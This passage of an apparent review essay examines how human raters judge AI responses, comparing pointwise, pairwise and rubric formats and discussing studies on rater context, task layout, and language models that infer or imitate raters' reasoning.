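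The effect of precedents on errors from irrelevant similarity depends on how the developer chooses the cases. Hahn and colleagues found their effect with examples that illustrated a rule, which is how many guidelines use examples. If every failed example in a guideline is a long answer with bullet points, raters may become suspicious of bullet points even though the guideline never mentions them. A search for similar text could make this worse, because it tends to find answers on the same topic or in the same style. In the example above, the search ranked the two deposit answers first, although neither shared B's mistake.

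Feng and colleagues' method of varying one thing at a time is a partial solution. A developer could pair each failed example with a nearly identical one that passed, so that the only difference is the false deadline. Raters would then have a similar-looking case for each verdict. Both cases might still influence them, but in opposite directions, so the effects should roughly cancel out.

Precedents could reduce the influence of typicality if they included conventional answers that were wrong and odd ones that were right. A collection built from ordinary traffic would contain few of either. Language models tend to write conventional text, so they might not produce such examples unless asked. Unusual responses would also have no close precedents, yet in Chen and Zhang's procedure, if a person marks none of the retrieved cases, the most similar one still determines the outcome. It would be safer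 to send such responses to another rater.

Finally, precedents can preserve ordinary mistakes. If a rater overlooks a false deadline and passes an answer, and her decision becomes a binding precedent, later raters will repeat her mistake in every similar case and agree with one another. If she also records her reason for passing the answer, the developer has a better chance of finding the mistake and removing the case.

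## What context raters share in different rating tasks

Precedents give raters the same past decisions to work from, but raters may still have different things in mind when they judge a new response. One might picture a tenant who wants to write to the landlord tonight, while another pictures a tenant preparing for a hearing. One might have just read a much better answer, and each might take "helpful" to mean something different. Raters can therefore differ in three kinds of context:

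- **User and purpose:** who is asking, what they already know, and what they will do with the answer
- **Alternatives:** the other responses that a rater can compare this one with
- **Standard:** what makes a response good, and how good it has to be to earn a particular score

The format of a rating task gives every rater some of this context and leaves each of them to fill in the rest.

| Format | User and purpose | Alternatives | Standard |
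|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise rating | Only what the request says | None, so raters fall back on responses they remember | The labels on the scale, such as "5 = excellent" |
| Pairwise comparison | Only what the request says | One other response, the same for everyone who judges the pair | The word "better", which raters have to interpret |
| Rubric scoring | What the request says, plus anything the criteria imply | None, as with pointwise rating | A list of criteria, though raters may read them differently |

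Raters learn little or nothing about the user from the formats themselves. A rater who doesn't know which country the tenant lives in can't tell whether Response B's seven-day rule is wrong, and a rubric with the criterion "states no false rule of law" won't help her. She would need to know the country or have a more specific criterion, such as "does not give the landlord a seven-day deadline".

### When scores reverse a shared preference

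Suppose two raters would give these scores out of 10 to two responses, X and Y:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Rater 2 | 5 | 3 |

Two raters both prefer response X to response Y by 2 points, but rater 2 scores every response 3 points lower than rater 1 does. To save money, a developer asks each rater to score only one response. Rater 1 gives Y a 6 and rater 2 gives X a 5, so Y wins even though both raters think X is better.

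If the developer had assigned the responses the other way round, X would have won 8 to 3. X can therefore finish 1 point behind or 5 points ahead, which averages to the true difference of 2. So if many raters score each response and the developer assigns them at random, differences in strictness should roughly cancel out. With only one or two raters per response, the winner can depend on which raters scored which response. The developer could also ask both raters to score both responses, which would give X an average of 6.5 and Y an average of 4.5.

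A pairwise comparison fixes this problem because each rater judges both responses by her own standard. Rater 1 and rater 2 both choose X, even though one is stricter. But their choices don't show how good they think X is. A third rater who would give X a 2 and Y a 1 also chooses X. If a response needs at least a 5 to be fit for users, rater 1 would accept both responses, rater 2 only X, and the third rater neither, but the comparison records the same choice for all three.

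A reward model fitted to the choices lacks the same information. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so it gives X the same probability of winning whether the scores are 8 and 6 or 2 and 0. A chatbot trained with that model may learn to prefer the less harmful of two false answers about deposits, but the scores alone can't show that either answer is acceptable.

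Raters still have to decide what "better" means, and seeing the responses together may give them a new reason to choose one. The page-long answer about the deposit might seem thorough on its own but padded next to a four-sentence answer.

### Comparisons, rubrics and scores

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone argued that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can put a value on one of them. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for legal work by AI models. Fifty-one practising lawyers judged outputs for 30 tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favour or drafting questions for prospective jurors.

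There is no independent measure of how good a legal memo is, so the researchers tried to create outputs that differed in quality. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" outputs for each task by asking for different levels of six qualities, including precision and nuance. They checked which judging method put the outputs in the intended order. On each task, a lawyer either scored one output from each level with a rubric written by legal experts, or compared the three outputs in pairs. The lawyers switched methods after each task and couldn't declare a tie between two outputs.

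| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| How often the higher-quality output came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average correlation between the lawyers' combined ranking and the intended order | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The correlations make the gap look larger than it is for a single lawyer. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each of them independently had a 67% chance of choosing the better output, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. A developer who can afford only one lawyer per pair should expect accuracy closer to 67%.

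The difference in time is also specific to this design. Three outputs form three pairs, so both methods required three judgements per task. Ten outputs would need ten scores, which would take about 47 minutes at the median speed, whereas comparing all 45 pairs would take about 86 minutes. Developers can save time by skipping many of the pairs.

A bigger problem is that the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so anyone who always chose the longer output would have scored almost perfectly. To address this, the researchers had Claude rewrite the lower-quality output in 300 pairs to be longer than the excellent one, and then had 12 of the lawyers judge those pairs again. The lawyers chose the excellent output 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% afterwards.

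Yang and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much of the original preference went with length:

share before = 50% + other differences + length

share after = 50% + other differences − length

Length then accounts for half of the drop, or 13.3 percentage points, which is about 66% of the lawyers' original preference for the excellent output. Other differences account for the remaining 7.0 points of that preference. The model assumes that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting the other output changed only its length. The second assumption is doubtful because a longer memo may contain more useful analysis. The estimate is also imprecise, as the share not explained by length, about 34%, could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

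On this estimate, lawyers would choose the excellent output about 57% of the time if length favoured neither side, not much above the 54.2% for rubrics. But the rubric scores might depend on length too, and the follow-up tested only comparisons. So the study is good evidence that comparisons are faster in a task like this, but weak evidence that they capture legal quality better.

The rubrics did badly partly because they rarely separated the outputs. Outputs from different levels received equal points on the same criterion about three-quarters of the time. For instance, two memos can both earn points for mentioning an exception, even if only one explains it well. A rubric gives raters a common standard, but that standard may be too coarse for the differences a developer cares about. However, a rubric that sensibly ignored extra length would also do badly in this test.

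In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much experts agreed when they compared pairs and when they gave simple scores instead of using rubrics. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings of three types, such as landscapes, with five experts and 50 paintings per type. They scored every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including composition and brush technique. They also compared 612 pairs of paintings of each type on the same qualities, with ties allowed.

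The experts' rankings were more alike when the researchers derived them from comparisons rather than scores. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for scores. Comparisons produced more agreement for 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

Each painting appeared in about 24 pairs but received only one score from each expert on each quality, so the comparisons provided far more information. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still did better when they equalised the number of judgements. Part of the remaining gap may come from the scale, because sorting 50 paintings into five scores leaves many of them tied.

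To recover information that comparisons leave out, the researchers also picked paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on and used them as fixed points, or *anchors*, to place the rest of the ranking on the 1-to-5 scale. The scores from two ranking methods differed by an average of 0.16 points with the anchors and 0.28 without them. A developer could do something similar by having raters compare many responses and also score a few of them.

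Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found that comparing responses had no advantage over scoring them in how well raters agreed. They had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, with two students on each pair. Each student scored the responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, said which of the two was better and by how much. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the comparisons. Agreement on which response was better, ignoring by how much, was 0.38 when inferred from the scores and 0.40 when students chose directly.

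Students agreed with each other about equally in both formats, but the same student often answered differently in each. A student's direct choice matched their scores on only 60% of pairs. Most pairs that caused large disagreements in one format also did not do so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats probably measure different things. That may be right, but some of the mismatch is probably ordinary inconsistency. People often change their answers when they judge a pair again in the same format, and the study did not test for this because no student repeated a pair that way.

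The students' instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. If the students disagreed mostly because they had different standards, showing them two responses at once wouldn't have helped much. Experts on painting share established criteria, so the format may matter more for them.

None of these three studies tests the situation in the two-rater example. The lawyers scored one output from every level, the experts scored every painting of their type, and the students scored both responses in each pair, so a strict rater lowered the scores of all the alternatives. Scores would probably do worse when a developer has different people score different responses.

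### Telling raters about the user

A developer can give raters the same picture of the user by adding details to the request. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tried this with requests from five collections that researchers use to test models, keeping 1,881 that three language models all classified as too vague to answer well without more information.

The language models then wrote follow-up questions for each request, along with several possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one question was whether the user had hypertension. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked an answer to each question so that together they described a consistent user. The users were invented, but people who checked a sample found about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the sets of answers realistic.

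People recruited through Prolific compared responses from two models under one of three conditions. In the first, neither the raters nor the models saw the added context; in the second, only the raters saw it; and in the third, both did. Three people judged the responses to each of 100 requests for every pair of models and every condition.

| Models | Result | No context | Raters see context | Raters and models see context |
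|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Agreement | 71% | 75% | 76% |
| | Wins | 40% to 49% | 41% to 51% | 53% to 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Agreement | 66% | 71% | 75% |
| | Wins | 59% to 38% | 46% to 36% | 56% to 24% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | Agreement | 71% | 74% | 74% |
| | Wins | 39% to 54% | 37% to 50% | 49% to 34% |

Agreement between raters rose in all six cases when they saw the context, but the only statistically significant increase was for Claude and Llama when the models were also given the context. The percentages overstate agreement because they count the choices that matched the majority. If three people chose between two responses by tossing coins, 75% of their choices would match the majority on average. If they also declared a tie a fifth of the time, the figure would be about 65%. So the raters agreed only slightly more than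 chance without context, and perhaps a little more with it.

When only the raters saw the context, they preferred the same models as before. Their preferred model changed for two of the three pairs once the models had seen the context too, which suggests that GPT-4o and Gemma were better at adapting to a particular user. Each figure comes from at most 100 requests, so a lead as small as 49% to 40% could easily be due to chance.

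LLM judges reacted more strongly than people did. Their preferred model changed for all three pairs when the judges saw context that the models hadn't seen. GPT-4o, for example, went from losing to Gemini (39% to 53%) to beating it (54% to 46%). Malaviya and colleagues suggest that LLM judges check more systematically whether a response meets each condition in the context. A developer who uses LLM judges to save money might therefore see a reversal that people's ratings wouldn't show.

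Context also seemed to change the reasons raters gave. When people and LLM judges had the context, they mentioned surface qualities such as style and length 5 to 7 percentage points less often in their written justifications, and mentioned content more often. As with other stated reasons, this doesn't prove that style influenced their choices less.

Before choosing, the human raters who saw the context also marked whether each response satisfied each of the follow-up answers. This gave them something like a rubric as well as facts about the user, and either one could have increased agreement or turned their attention to content. Agreement was between 77% and 83% on requests where one response satisfied more of the answers than the other, which suggests that the checklist gave raters a clearer basis for choosing. A simple test would be to give some raters the facts without the checklist.

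Without context about the user, raters may imagine someone like themselves, and the model's answer may assume a similar user. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated GPT-4o's ordinary answers as most relevant to people from Western cultures and people with middle or high incomes. This evidence is tentative because Gemini's ratings matched people's own only weakly to moderately. But if the answers do suit these groups best, a rater from a similar background might not notice an assumption in them, such as that everyone can afford a lawyer.

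### Screen layout, question order and feedback

Small changes to a rating task can change raters' answers even when everyone has the same definitions. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to one of five task layouts and had them decide whether tweets contained offensive language, hate speech, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions and examples at the start and could look up the definitions at any time.

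| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| For each tweet, hate speech and then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each tweet, offensive language and then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for every tweet, then offensive language for every tweet | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for every tweet, then hate speech for every tweet | 59.0% | 31.8% |

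People found the least of both when the questions were on the same screen. They could tick both boxes, but some may have ticked one that fitted and moved on. Survey researchers call settling for a good enough answer *satisficing*. Separate screens required people to answer each question.

Order mattered most when people went through all their tweets twice. They marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when asked about offensiveness in the first round, and 54.4% when asked in the second. Kern and colleagues suggest that people may have been tired by the second round. Beck and colleagues (2022) had found a larger effect for hate speech, which people reported in 46.6% of tweets when asked about it first and 39.3% when asked about it second.

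Because Kern and colleagues assigned people at random, the layout very probably caused these differences. The differences may not be the same size for AI outputs, but many rating tasks also put several questions on one screen. If raters have to say whether each answer about the deposit is accurate before they choose the better one, they may give accuracy more weight. If they choose first, they may later judge accuracy to fit that choice.

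Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, collected ratings in two steps so that detailed questions would not influence the overall choice. More than 1,900 native speakers of ten Indian languages listened to pairs of recordings from text-to-speech programs and either chose the better one or marked the pair as "both good" or "both bad". The website then locked their answer and showed them six detailed questions about qualities such as expressiveness and background noise.

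The "both good" and "both bad" options are an easy way to keep some of the information that a plain comparison loses. The third rater in the earlier example, who would give X a 2 and Y a 1, could mark both as bad, but she would no longer record that X was slightly better. A developer who wants both pieces of information could ask for a choice first and then ask whether either response is good enough.

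Once the choice is locked, raters can't change it to match their detailed answers, but they can still adjust the detailed answers to match the choice. The researchers trained a program to predict the overall choice from the six detailed answers, and it was right 86% of the time on languages it hadn't been trained on. They conclude that raters use similar criteria across languages. But a rater who already preferred one recording might have favored it in all six detailed answers, which would also make her choice easy to predict.

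Each rater judged 150 sentences, so knowing the questions could still have influenced their later choices. Anand and colleagues didn't test the effect of locking, which would have required randomly assigning some raters to answer the detailed questions first.

Raters can also learn a common standard from the researchers. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of raters for about a year as they wrote and reviewed conversations with a chatbot that answers from documents. One group worked at the researchers' company and could talk to them directly. The other worked for an outside service and received all instructions and feedback through an intermediary.

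The group in direct contact with the researchers produced better conversations, but fewer and less varied ones. Direct feedback is a plausible reason, because people could find out what the researchers wanted when the instructions were unclear. But that group was also paid by the hour, while the outside group had a financial incentive for each task, so pay could explain some of the difference in care and speed. The work involved writing as well as judging, so Rosenthal and colleagues offer only indirect evidence about people who just rate responses.

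This kind of feedback makes sense if raters have to apply a legal or medical standard. But if the developer wants to know what ordinary users like, frequent corrections could lead raters to apply the developer's standards instead of users' own, and agreement among raters would then be weak evidence of what users like.

### What thinking aloud can reveal in each format

A think-aloud session can show how a rater has filled in missing context. The remarks below are invented examples of what raters might say while judging answers about the deposit.

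| Format | What the rater says (invented) | What a researcher could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise rating | "Better than the last few. Maybe a 4." | She is comparing the response with recent ones |
| Pairwise comparison | "They've both got the deadline wrong, so I'll take the short one." | She thinks both responses are bad, and length may have settled the choice |
| Rubric scoring | "It does say to ask for a list, but you'd never find it. Okay, tick." | The criterion doesn't cover her objection |
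| Any format | "He probably just wants to know what to write." | She has imagined a purpose that the request doesn't mention |

Pointwise rating is the best format for learning how a rater understands the scale, because she has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. It is less useful for learning how she would weigh one good quality against another, because she may praise a short answer for being clear and a long one for being thorough without deciding which quality matters more to her.

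Comparing two responses makes a rater choose, but she may talk only about how they differ. If both tell a tenant to send photos, that advice can't help her choose, so she may never mention it even if she considers it essential. She may also never mention a false deadline that appears in both. After she chooses, the researcher can ask what she would have wanted from either response.

When raters use a rubric, their comments are most useful for finding criteria that people interpret differently or that miss something important. The comments are less useful for showing what raters would notice on their own, as with the NASA scientists and false citations. A researcher who wants both could have raters think aloud without a rubric first, then give them the rubric and a new set of responses.

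Telling raters facts about the user, such as where the tenant lives, could also hide what they would otherwise assume. If the real task shows only the request, the think-aloud session should too. The researcher can ask raters afterwards who they thought was asking. If their answers vary, the developer could add the missing facts to the real task and see whether agreement improves.

Thinking aloud could also help explain why the same person gives different answers in different formats. Suppose one of Dsouza and Kovatchev's students scored Y higher than X but chose X when the two were side by side. She might have noticed an error in Y only because X contradicted it, started to care about length, or just been inconsistent. A researcher could record her thinking aloud in both formats and have her repeat some pairs in the same format, to see whether switching formats changes her answers more often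 than repetition alone.

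## Language models that reconstruct or imitate raters' reasoning

Think-aloud sessions take a long time to run, transcribe and code, and even short written reasons are expensive. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad et al., 2026), experienced raters compared pairs of AI responses on five criteria and wrote a reason for each choice. Each pair took about 12 minutes and cost about $5 at the average pay of $25 an hour, so a dataset of 40,000 pairs would cost about $200,000. Ratings without reasons are much more plentiful, so some researchers have tried using language models to fill in the missing reasoning.

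### Inferring reasoning from labels

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, call the reasoning behind a rating a *thinking trace*. They infer one for each rated item in three steps:

1. A language model gets the item and the guideline that the human raters used. It reasons step by step and ends with a rating. It does this 16 times.
2. The researchers discard every trace that ends in a different rating from the human one.
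3. They keep the first trace that remains. If no trace matches, they have none for that item.

For example, if people rated the page-long answer about the deposit a 2, the researchers would keep the first trace that ended in a 2, regardless of which fault in the answer it described.

The researchers used the traces to train a small model to write a trace and then a rating, which turned it into a specialised LLM judge. They also used the traces to rewrite the guideline for larger models that they couldn't train. A language model summarised ten traces for each score into step-by-step instructions. It also wrote a fuller description of each score, based on typical criticisms from another 50 traces.

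One original guideline was to give a story a 2 for complexity if it was "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". Under the new version, the judge had to look for characters, events and themes, then check whether the story developed and connected them.

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on short stories, student essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot responses. They measured agreement with human ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put every pair of items in the same order and 0 when the two sets are unrelated. The table shows the results obtained using traces from the model DeepSeek-R1. The figures for guidelines are averages over four large models, including GPT-5.

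| What the judge rated | Small model, before training | Small model, after training | Large models, original guideline | Large models, new guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: complexity | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Stories: engagement | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Student essays | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Summaries: consistency | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
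| Translations | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Chatbot responses: correctness | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Chatbot responses: helpfulness | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The average gains are modest. If no scores were tied, a rise from 0.20 to 0.28 would mean that the judge and the human raters ordered 64% of pairs the same way, up from 60%. The large models also agreed more with one another when they used the new guidelines. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these guidelines might help human raters too, but they didn't test this.

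Training made the small model much worse at judging how engaging a story was. The researchers suspect this was because they had too few good examples. Engagement also depends heavily on taste, and the human score for each story was the median of several people's ratings, so there may have been no single line of reasoning to find. For stories, summaries and translations, the researchers had also removed the items on which people disagreed most, so we learn least from the method about the cases where raters' reasons would be most useful.

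### Whether a matching trace is the rater's reasoning

Zhang and colleagues couldn't compare the traces with the original raters' thinking because they had no record of it. They acknowledge this and say they want to know only whether the traces are useful. But they conclude that the traces are "high-fidelity proxies" for people's reasoning, which their results don't show.

A trace can pass the filter by luck. A model that picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would have a 20% chance of matching the human score each time. Over 16 attempts, it would match at least once for about 97% of items (1 − 0.8¹⁶). DeepSeek-R1 doesn't guess at random, but finding one matching trace in 16 is still weak evidence that it reasons as people do.

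The filter also can't distinguish between two reasons that lead to the same label. Suppose a model writes 16 traces about the two deposit answers, all concluding that A is better. In 12 of them the reason is that B gets the law wrong, and in four it is that B is too long. All 16 pass, so the method has a 75% chance of keeping a trace about the law, whether or not the rater noticed the legal error.

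More labels from the same rater could help. If she also chose a short, false answer over a long, accurate one, a trace that put accuracy first would usually lead to the wrong label, and the filter would remove it. Zhang and colleagues suggest inferring each rater's traces separately as future work. This would still require pairs on which the possible reasons lead to different choices.

The improvement in agreement doesn't depend on the traces being faithful, either. When the researchers trained the small model on ratings alone, its average tau was 0.19, slightly lower than before training. This suggests that the traces helped, but a model trained on ratings alone also stops reasoning before it answers, so any sensible reasoning might have helped, whether or not it resembled a person's.

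In another test, the researchers gave a model the human rating and asked it to explain how someone could have reached it. These after-the-fact explanations also produced better guidelines on all three tasks. For the correctness of chatbot responses, they worked about as well as the original traces (0.38 against 0.37). Evidently, an explanation written to fit a known rating can improve a judge even if it doesn't describe how anyone reached that rating.

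Evidence from other tasks also shows that we can infer little about a model's reasoning from a matching verdict. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, reports that the quality of a model's reasoning had almost no relation to whether its prediction matched the court's decision. Mikhailov and colleagues found that LLM judges could write reasons that supported their own verdicts even when people had reached different ones, so a coherent trace isn't necessarily close to what a person would say.

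*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and models' reasons directly. Three people and several models judged each of 500 short moral problems. For one group of problems, anyone who judged an action wrong also chose which of ten principles it violated, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises.

Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the same verdict as most of the people on 88% to 89% of all problems. The researchers measured how similar two judges' chosen principles were by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number either chose. If one judge chose harm and justice and another chose harm and respect, the overlap would be one principle out of three, or 0.33.

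| Who chose the principles | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.42 |
| A person and a model | 0.35 |
| Two of the leading models | 0.69 |

People and models differed only a little more than people differed from one another, so the first two figures aren't strong evidence that models reason very differently from people. The third figure is a bigger problem for inferring human reasoning from models, because different models tend to choose the same principles. Traces from several models could therefore look like independent confirmation while leaving out much of the variety in people's reasons. The people's choices were also stated reasons, so even a perfect match wouldn't show what caused their verdicts.

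### Models in place of people who think aloud

A model can also generate a think-aloud report without a label to match. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) tested how realistic such reports are, using 630 remarks from ten students who had thought aloud while solving chemistry problems in tutoring programs. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to act as a novice student and produce the next remark. The model saw the student's previous remark in both conditions, and in one it also saw the problem, the student's earlier answers and the program's feedback.

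The model's remarks were longer than the students' and followed much more smoothly from what came before. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and rebuilt the whole problem. Extra context made the model's remarks slightly more similar to the students' real ones, but doubled the gap in smoothness between them.

The models overestimated how well students would do, which is why the paper's title calls them "confident". Students got about 36% of steps right, but when GPT-4.1 was asked for the probability that a student would get the next step right, its answers averaged 69% with little context and 83% with more. It was also barely better than chance at predicting which steps a student would get right. The overestimate was much smaller when the model only had to answer yes or no, so part of the problem may be that it handles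 probabilities badly.

The researchers kept their instructions simple and didn't ask for hesitation or mistakes. A newer model with better instructions might sound more like a student. But a researcher listening to a rater wants to know where that particular rater hesitates. In the invented transcript about the deposit, the most useful remark was "Hm, seven days? Not sure I follow that." A model could easily produce a similar remark, but it would be evidence about the rater only if she had been unsure at that point.

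The low similarity between real and generated remarks is hard to interpret, because Borchers and colleagues don't report how similar two students' remarks are at the same step. The comparison of smoothness is more informative, since they measured it for both the students and the model. But the students were solving problems, and people who rate AI responses might speak in fuller sentences.

### Whether models explain experts better than experts do

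In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 real conversations in which a child made a mistake in mathematics. Each conversation had a reply from a novice tutor and a better reply that an expert teacher wrote later. The researchers had GPT-4o extract the experts' thinking process as a list of steps, then compared the list with a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

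"Better" in the title refers to how well the steps worked as advice. In the first study, GPT-4o replied to new mistakes using either the model's list or the framework, then scored the replies from 0 to 10 on how useful, caring and human-sounding they were. Replies written with the list scored 0.25 points higher on average. In the second study, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics wrote replies with different kinds of advice or none. The average gap between their scores and the experts' was 0.52 points smaller with the model's list than with the framework.

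The advantage of the model's list was mostly in how caring the replies seemed, and neither study found a clear difference in usefulness. The list's instructions were to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, and about 60% of the replies that novices wrote after seeing it opened with something like "Good try". With the framework, tutors had to choose from ten strategies and ten intentions, and encouragement was only one option in each set. The framework may have done worse because it was harder to use, not because the experts had described themselves badly.

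Two other results suggest that the list didn't simply describe the experts' thinking. GPT-4o's replies with the list scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies, and it's unclear why they would if the list only described what experts do. General tips about correcting students, taken from a college website and not derived from these experts, also led to about the same overall score as the list. The list did lead to more useful replies than the tips, so the model probably learned something from it that was specific to teaching mathematics.

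GPT-4o's scores agreed fairly well with those of eight experienced tutors (a correlation of 0.71), and using other models as scorers gave similar results. So there is reasonable evidence that the list is good advice, at least for sounding supportive. Researchers could test whether it also explains the experts' replies by measuring how well people who have read it predict those replies to new mistakes. They could also look for signs of each step in recordings of the experts thinking aloud.

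The same distinction applies to ratings. A model might turn thousands of labels into a guideline that helps new raters match experienced ones. The guideline would be valuable even if the experienced raters had reasoned differently.

### Learning how one rater explains

The methods so far mostly describe groups, but raters also have individual habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied whether these habits are stable enough for a model to learn. It used two datasets, each with explanations from the same four people, who said whether one sentence followed from another in the first dataset and scored how closely two texts matched in meaning in the second.

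The researchers first tried to identify which of the four people had written an explanation. A program converted each label and explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then removed the part it shared with the sentences. In the first dataset, the program identified the right person from a single explanation 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Averaging 50 explanations by the same person raised its accuracy to 96.4%, because differences in topic tend to cancel out while the person's habits remain.

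Some of these habits are only stylistic, such as writing at length or using words like "might". The four people could still be identified almost perfectly from groups of explanations after the researchers removed the effects of such features, so style probably doesn't fully explain the differences between them. Chen and colleagues describe the pattern as a mixture of how people interpret the task, which labels they choose and how they write, and don't claim to have isolated anyone's reasoning.

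The researchers compared three ways of getting a model to imitate each person. They showed it 50 of the person's past answers, trained it on hundreds of them, or added a further step they call *cross-annotator preference optimization* (CAPO). CAPO presents two people's explanations of the same item, usually with the same or nearly the same label, and trains the model to prefer the target person's. It treats the other explanation as less typical of that person, not as wrong.

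Training worked better than showing examples, and CAPO usually improved the imitation a little further. In one test, another language model compared an imitation with all four people's real answers to the same item and picked the person it most resembled. When the imitations came from the better of the two models that Chen and colleagues trained, the judging model picked the intended person 33% of the time in the first dataset and 56% in the second. Large groups of imitations were much easier to recognise than single ones.

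In one example, the model had learned the kind of objection a rater makes but didn't reproduce her specific objection. The first sentence was "I guess history repeats itself, Jane." The second said that the speaker truly thought the earlier situation showed this. The real rater objected that nothing in the first sentence specified *what* showed that history repeats itself. The CAPO imitation objected that the first sentence didn't mention what the speaker truly thought. Both objections were that the first sentence didn't support a claim in the second, but they were about different claims.

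A developer therefore shouldn't treat the reasons such a model generates for a rater's unexplained choices as the rater's own. The model also reproduces any faults in the explanations it learned from. If a rater habitually praises clarity when she really prefers short answers, a model that imitates her well will produce explanations that praise clarity too. The method still requires developers to collect hundreds of explanations from each rater.

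It could be more useful for finding how raters differ. If one rater regularly objects to missing evidence and another doesn't, the developer could write test items where that difference should change their choices. Developers should be careful about publishing explanations under anonymous ID numbers. A rater is much easier to identify in a group of four than among thousands, but even among thousands, a large collection of one person's explanations may be recognisable.

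### Showing raters suggested reasons

Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise between inferring raters' reasons and asking raters to write them. A model would write several possible reasoning traces for a rating, and the rater would pick the one closest to her own thinking. This would be quicker than writing, and she could reject traces that were clearly wrong, but reading them might change what she thinks.

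Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) found in *Arguments that Alter Minds* that model-written arguments can shift people's judgements even about everyday matters. They chose one right and one wrong answer to each of 100 common-sense questions. People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and were shown an argument for the answer, an argument against it, or both, all written by GPT-4o. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was "bedroom", and the argument against it was that people often share one.

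The researchers collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with earlier ratings of the same answers without any argument. The table shows how much the average rating changed for each of the two question sets.

| What people saw | Right answers, social questions | Wrong answers, social questions | Right answers, general questions | Wrong answers, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for | −0.26 | +0.47 | −0.44 | +0.45 |
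| Argument against | −1.39 | −0.49 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | +0.05 | −0.65 | −0.17 |

Arguments against an answer had the largest effect, lowering the ratings of right answers by more than a point. Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible but right answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious can make people doubt it. If someone argues that a bedroom is a *plausible* place to listen to the radio, readers may conclude that it is only plausible.

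The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of participants could explain some of these changes, including the odd drop for right answers. Those differences are less likely to explain why arguments for and against moved ratings so far apart, since the researchers collected both sets for the new study. Palta and colleagues also report that the higher an answer's original rating, the less its rating rose afterwards, which they call anchoring. Some of this would happen without anchoring, because an average of five ratings that is high partly by chance will tend to be lower the next time.

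This is another argument for collecting the rating first. If the first deposit rater reads "B states a false rule about deadlines" before she chooses, she may reject B for a reason that hadn't occurred to her. The developer's label and reason would then match, but both would come partly from the model.

Locking the rating protects the label, but the reason a rater gives may still be inaccurate. People in choice blindness experiments defended choices they hadn't made, so a rater could easily mistake a well-written account of something she never thought for her own reasoning. Palta and colleagues didn't test this, because their participants rated answers without reporting their own reasoning.

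A developer trying the method could have the rater type a few words of her own before she sees the suggestions, and include "none of these" as an option. Some suggestions should be decoys that support the same choice for a reason she couldn't have had, such as praising A for mentioning a court fee that A never mentions. If raters often pick the decoys, the developer would know not to trust their other selections.
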